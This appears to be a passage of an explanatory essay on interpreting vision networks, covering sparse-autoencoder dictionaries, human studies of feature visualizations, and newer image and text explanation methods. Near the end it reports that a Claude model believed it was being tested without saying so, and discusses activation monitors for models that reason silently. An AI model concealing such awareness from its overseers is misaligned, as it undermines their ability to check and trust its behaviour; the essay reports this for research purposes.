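Bozoukov also cites a 2024 blog post in which Gorton found interpretable directions in mixed5b, the layer whose collages were nonsensical. If that finding holds up, the layer does represent meaningful things, but looking at single channels is a poor way to find them.

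### What the larger dictionary costs

A dictionary of neurons omits activations only because the display stops after the first few, and a longer row would restore them. A dictionary of SAE features also omits whatever part of the activation vector the SAE fails to reconstruct, and that part is missing even from the full list.

Some directions also end up unused. Bricken and colleagues found that parts of the SAE stopped activating during training, and they periodically reset these to represent vectors that the SAE had been reconstructing badly. Bozoukov mentions a much larger SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million directions were active. The active directions still need pictures, and someone has to interpret them. The 2018 notebook needs a few hours to make the icons for a layer, so making 16 times as many at that speed would take days.

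There is also no single correct dictionary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions against treating an SAE as revealing "the" unique set of features. The method also assumes that features are directions, which may be only partly true. The Alignment Forum post cites a result from researchers at Conjecture, who scaled the activations of one GoogLeNet layer and found that this changed the meaning of what later layers represented. Scaling doesn't change direction, so direction alone could not have determined the meaning.

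### Dictionaries for vision transformers

Recent work mostly applies SAEs to vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and compute an activation vector for each, as GoogLeNet does for each position. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, built something close to a semantic dictionary with 24,576 entries. A user selects one or more patches, and the program sums each direction's strength over them and shows the strongest directions. For each direction, it displays real images that activate it strongly, with the relevant patches highlighted, instead of a generated icon.

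Stevens and colleagues also tested whether a direction affects the output, by changing its strength and running the rest of the network. They first added the SAE's reconstruction error back to the vector, so that they could attribute any change in the output to the chosen direction rather than to the error.

SAE directions need the same checks as neurons. In CLIP, a model trained on images and text, one direction responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the paving pattern of Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. When the researchers looked for an equivalent in DINOv2, a model trained only on images, they found a direction that responded to Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most strongly showed lamps. Judging it by the Brazilian pictures alone would have given it the wrong meaning.

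The largest effort to label such directions by hand is probably *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), which annotated about 6,600 of them across all layers of three models, though still only 200 per layer. It used only SAEs that left less than 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained. For each direction, the annotators saw the images, patches and class that activated it most. One direction in an early layer detected L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lined up with the patch grid, so the label "corner" would be correct for only some corners.

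Researchers still use generated pictures. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) generated them for SAE directions in ResNet-18, an image classifier. The picture for one direction started as noise and developed the texture of a golf ball. Flovik paired it with heatmaps showing which parts of real photographs activated the direction.

Researchers still lack a good measure of whether a learned entry has a single meaning. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained SAEs on the patches of several vision models and compared common quality measures, such as reconstruction error, sparsity and overlap between directions. The measures did not correlate with one another, or with a score meant to measure how well a description predicts a direction's activations. Chiaburu and colleagues argue that a dictionary can be large and sparse, with little overlap between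 its directions, and still have entries that mean nothing to people. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automated scores for language models fail to separate trained networks from random ones, so a high score could reflect patterns in the data instead of anything the network learned.

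## Whether a picture tells people what a neuron detects

Even if a channel has one clear meaning, people must be able to read that meaning from its icon, which is the second assumption Olah and colleagues named in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. They had checked this themselves for GoogLeNet by comparing generated pictures with the range of photographs that activate a neuron, but did not test it on other people.

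### The case for generated pictures

Olah and colleagues preferred pictures generated by optimization to photographs because optimization leaves out things that merely correlate with what a neuron detects, such as the grass below most snouts. They also preferred pictures to words. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in how long and droopy the ears are and in what surrounds them, and the label "floppy ear" would hide those differences. Some familiar sights have no good name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. A network may also learn visual patterns that are alien to people. For a network that processes audio, Olah and colleagues expected sound clips to work best.

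A picture's extra detail helps only if the viewer can tell which details matter. If the icons for two floppy-ear detectors differ in ear length, colour and background, the icons don't show which of these differences affect the activations.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how much people learn from such pictures. Participants saw two photographs and had to pick the one that activated a GoogLeNet channel very strongly. The other activated it very weakly. As a guide, they had nine images that activate the channel strongly and nine that activate it weakly. These were either all generated or all real photographs. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

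The ten people in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with generated images and 92% with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, 23 people did about as well with photographs, at 91%, but chose correctly only 72% of the time with generated images. Experts did no better than novices. Channels picked for their clear visualizations gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones, so an unlucky choice of channels does not explain the gap between photographs and generated images.

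A semantic dictionary shows one picture per channel. Participants who saw a single strongly activating image were right 65% of the time when it was generated and 73% when it was a photograph. If they either knew the answer or guessed with a 50% chance of being right, they knew it in about 30% of trials with a generated image and about 46% with a photograph.

One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as a guide to other photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that the purpose is to explain how channels respond to natural images, and a semantic dictionary has the same purpose. Unlike the participants, a dictionary's reader knows which spot in the photograph the icons refer to and can look there for a match. On the other hand, the participants saw the most extreme photographs available and learned after each trial whether they were right.

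The baseline of 50% may also be too low for the version with eighteen reference images. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated that kind of test but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. Apparently, they could use the weakly activating references to work out what the unit does not respond to and rule out one photograph. Some of the 82% and the 92% may also come from elimination, though nobody has measured this effect for GoogLeNet. The single-image figures don't have this problem because those participants saw no weakly activating references.

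The same effect complicates comparisons between networks. In the 2023 study of nine models, Zimmermann and colleagues measured 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32 with photographs. Subtracting the baselines that Colin and colleagues found reverses the order, with gains of about 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 for ViT-B/32. The finding that no newer model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet also rests on scores that were not corrected for baselines.

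### Finding the part that matters

If generated pictures isolate what causes a channel to respond, people who have seen them should be able to predict how covering part of a photograph changes the channel's activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this on GoogLeNet in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more. Someone who has learned that a channel detects eyes, and not whole dog faces, should pick the copy in which the eyes are visible.

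Each group of fifty online participants saw a different kind of reference image, or none. Participants who saw generated images were right 68% of the time, and those who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time. Those who saw real photographs, or a mixture of photographs and generated images, were right 66% to 67% of the time, which is not significantly different from the result for generated images alone.

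People can beat chance without any references because the main object in a photograph usually matters most. Always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object is right 63% of the time. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores, since the paper's two first authors took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants.

The test could miss a small advantage for generated pictures, because a square of fixed size may cover several features at once, and people did worse when the two squares had similar effects on the activation. But if the argument about snouts and grass is right, people should do better at this task with generated pictures than with photographs, and there was no clear sign that they did.

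### Activations below the maximum

The 2023 study extended the two-photograph test to other networks, with more than 1,900 online participants. Photographs helped participants more than generated images did for every model that Zimmermann and colleagues tested with both, including a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Generated images did work better for that model than for the ordinary ResNet-50.

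They then made the task slightly harder for two networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained with CLIP's method. The reference images stayed the same, but the strong test photograph now came from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell close to chance with generated images and also dropped sharply with real photographs.

The activations tapered off smoothly from a single peak, with no separate cluster at the top to suggest that the most extreme photographs triggered a different kind of response, which could have made the test unfair. The study did not include this harder version for GoogLeNet, where people started from higher scores with generated images, so the drop there could be smaller.

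Readers of a semantic dictionary face the harder task most of the time, because an icon optimized for a channel's strongest response also stands for its weaker ones. By definition, a channel is in the top 1% of its own activations at one position in a hundred. Since mixed4d has 528 channels, a position has on average about 5.3 channels in their top 1% (528 × 0.01) but only about 0.5 in their top 0.1% (528 × 0.001). Even if every channel in its top 0.1% were in the row of four, these channels would account for only about 13% of the icons (0.528 / 4).

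This comparison is loose, because the study ranked whole photographs and the dictionary deals with single positions. The bars do not solve the problem, since they show the raw activation rather than how close it is to the channel's maximum. The notebook also gives readers an unusually favourable first impression, because it opens at the layer's largest activation.

### What a maximum leaves open

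In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) checked the pictures without human participants. They used the units in GoogLeNet's last layer because each one stands for a known class. They generated an image for each class, ran it through the network, and compared the activations in every layer with those produced by photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between two of different classes.

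Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the generated images scored close to 0. In those layers, the activations for an image generated for a cat class are no more similar to those for a photograph of a cat than to those for a photograph of a pizza. The similarity rises only in the last third. The generated images evidently produce the right output through different activations in the earlier layers than photographs do.

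Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. Their test cannot fully support that conclusion for a semantic dictionary, whose icons represent hidden channels rather than classes. Some gap between generated images and photographs is also expected, because photographs of one class often share a background that a generated image deliberately leaves out. But shared backgrounds alone seem unlikely to explain scores near 0 across so many layers.

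They also proved a limit on what any picture of a maximum can guarantee. Let f(x) be a unit's activation for an image x, and suppose someone knows which images give the lowest and highest values and what those values are. Guessing the midpoint for every other image is never wrong by more than

(f_max − f_min) / 2

If a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1,000, guessing 500 for every image is never off by more than 500. Geirhos and colleagues showed that, for neural networks in general, seeing the images that activate a unit most and least can't guarantee a smaller error, because for any unit there is another with the same extremes that behaves differently in between. The two images don't even guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

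The proof concerns the worst case. People in the experiments did better than chance, so real channels are more predictable than in the worst case. But channel 55 of mixed4e, which responds to both cats and cars, shows that the problem can arise in practice.

Someone with access to a network can also alter it so that its visualizations show unrelated pictures, while barely changing its behaviour on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore consider the visualizations unreliable for outside audits.

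### Using imperfect pictures

The 2018 article replies that a detector can be useful without being flawless, but this defends the neurons more than the icons. How reliably a neuron detects something doesn't determine how accurately its icon shows what that is, so even a perfect detector can have a misleading icon.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network, not to confirm claims about it, and always alongside other evidence such as dataset examples. The activation atlas work fits this advice, since the researchers pasted patches into photographs to test ideas they got from the pictures. Combining different kinds of pictures does not replace such a test, because in the 2021 experiment a mixture of photographs and generated images did no better than either kind alone.

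A reader's confidence is not a good check either. Colin and colleagues showed 377 people a generated picture, nine photographs and heatmaps for SAE features from six vision transformers. Some participants clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, and others described the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Confidence was highest for DINOv2's features, at 3.68, but participants scored lowest at locating them, with 71 on a scale where 50 is chance. They scored 86 for an ordinary classifier of matching size.

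Cammarata's informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that problems in GoogLeNet's design overloaded its later layers, and that the weak interpretability tools of the time made those layers look even less coherent. Cammarata reports that with later design improvements and the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. This explanation is a working hypothesis, and it disputes superposition as the cause of GoogLeNet's polysemantic neurons. If it is right, icons could work better for newer designs than the tests on GoogLeNet suggest, although the 2023 study found no such improvement in the newer networks it covered.

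There is still no accepted metric for human interpretability, so *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which applies feature visualization to image generators, relies on inspection by eye.

### Pictures that look like photographs

A newer approach is to generate pictures that stay close to natural images. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. Instead of searching for the single image with the highest score, they draw samples from the distribution

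q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

Here p(x) is how likely the image is under the diffusion model, s(x) is the feature's activation, and β is the weight given to the activation. With β = 1, if two images have the same p(x) but one has an activation 3 higher, the method produces that one about 20 times as often (e³ ≈ 20). In practice, the method follows the activation's gradient at each denoising step.

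Zhou and colleagues compared three methods of making pictures for 100 features of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, with the settings tuned to give similar activations. Four people rated how clearly each set of four pictures showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had produced the pictures. The new method averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for a method based on ordinary optimization and 1.95 for one that steers a diffusion model with text prompts. Two AI raters also rated the new method highest.

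These ratings measure how clear a concept looks, not whether the neuron detects it. Nobody in the study had to predict an activation, and the raters did not compare the pictures with real photographs. The reader also cannot easily tell what the diffusion model contributed to a picture, which is the difficulty that led Olah and colleagues to avoid using a second model. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. It is also slower than optimization.

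### Images compared with words

Zhou and colleagues also argue that text prompts lose visual detail, as the 2018 article did with its example of floppy ears. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Activation to Intervention* by giving the language model GPT-5.6-Terra information about an SAE feature and asking which of two new photographs activated it more. The two photographs were similar overall but differed strongly in how much they activated the feature. Each dataset had 1,000 features with five pairs each, and guessing would again give 50%. The same model wrote the text descriptions from images that strongly activated the features.

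For SAE features from DINOv3, the accuracies were:

| Information given to the judge | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Strongly activating images | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Strongly and weakly activating images | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| Both, plus edited images | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Images had a clear advantage over text for birds and cars, where the features are often subtle, but almost none for ImageNet's broader range of subjects. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because in a smaller run with 200 bird features, strongly activating images scored only 0.5 points higher than text.

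For birds and ImageNet, adding weakly activating images helped more than replacing text with images did, and for cars it helped about as much. Every icon in a semantic dictionary shows what raises a channel's activation, so readers have no weakly activating images for contrast. Some of the gain from adding those images could come from the kind of elimination that Colin and colleagues found, though the close match between the two test photographs makes elimination harder.

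These results support using images rather than words to show what a neuron detects, but they don't show that generated icons work better than photographs. The strongly and weakly activating images were all real, with the active regions highlighted in the strongly activating ones, and the judge was a machine rather than a person.

The edited images in the last row are generated differently from icons. Gu and colleagues strengthen or weaken one feature in the network's representation of a photograph and turn the result back into an image. The examples for one bird feature left it unclear whether the feature concerned the tail's colour, its pose or birds in flight. Strengthening the feature made the tail whiter, which suggested that the feature concerned colour. Edited images did better than both kinds of real image in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and network, the exception being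 ImageNet with DINOv3.

For language models, the 2018 argument about the medium supports using words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation vector in text and a second to rebuild the vector from that text. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the vector closely, so a description that leaves out too much gets a lower reward. It does not directly reward descriptions for being readable or true. The descriptions nevertheless helped Anthropic find cases in which its model Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not mention it.

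*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from seeking a full account of how networks work to developing tools that are more immediately useful for safety. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read their output may catch fewer problems. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.
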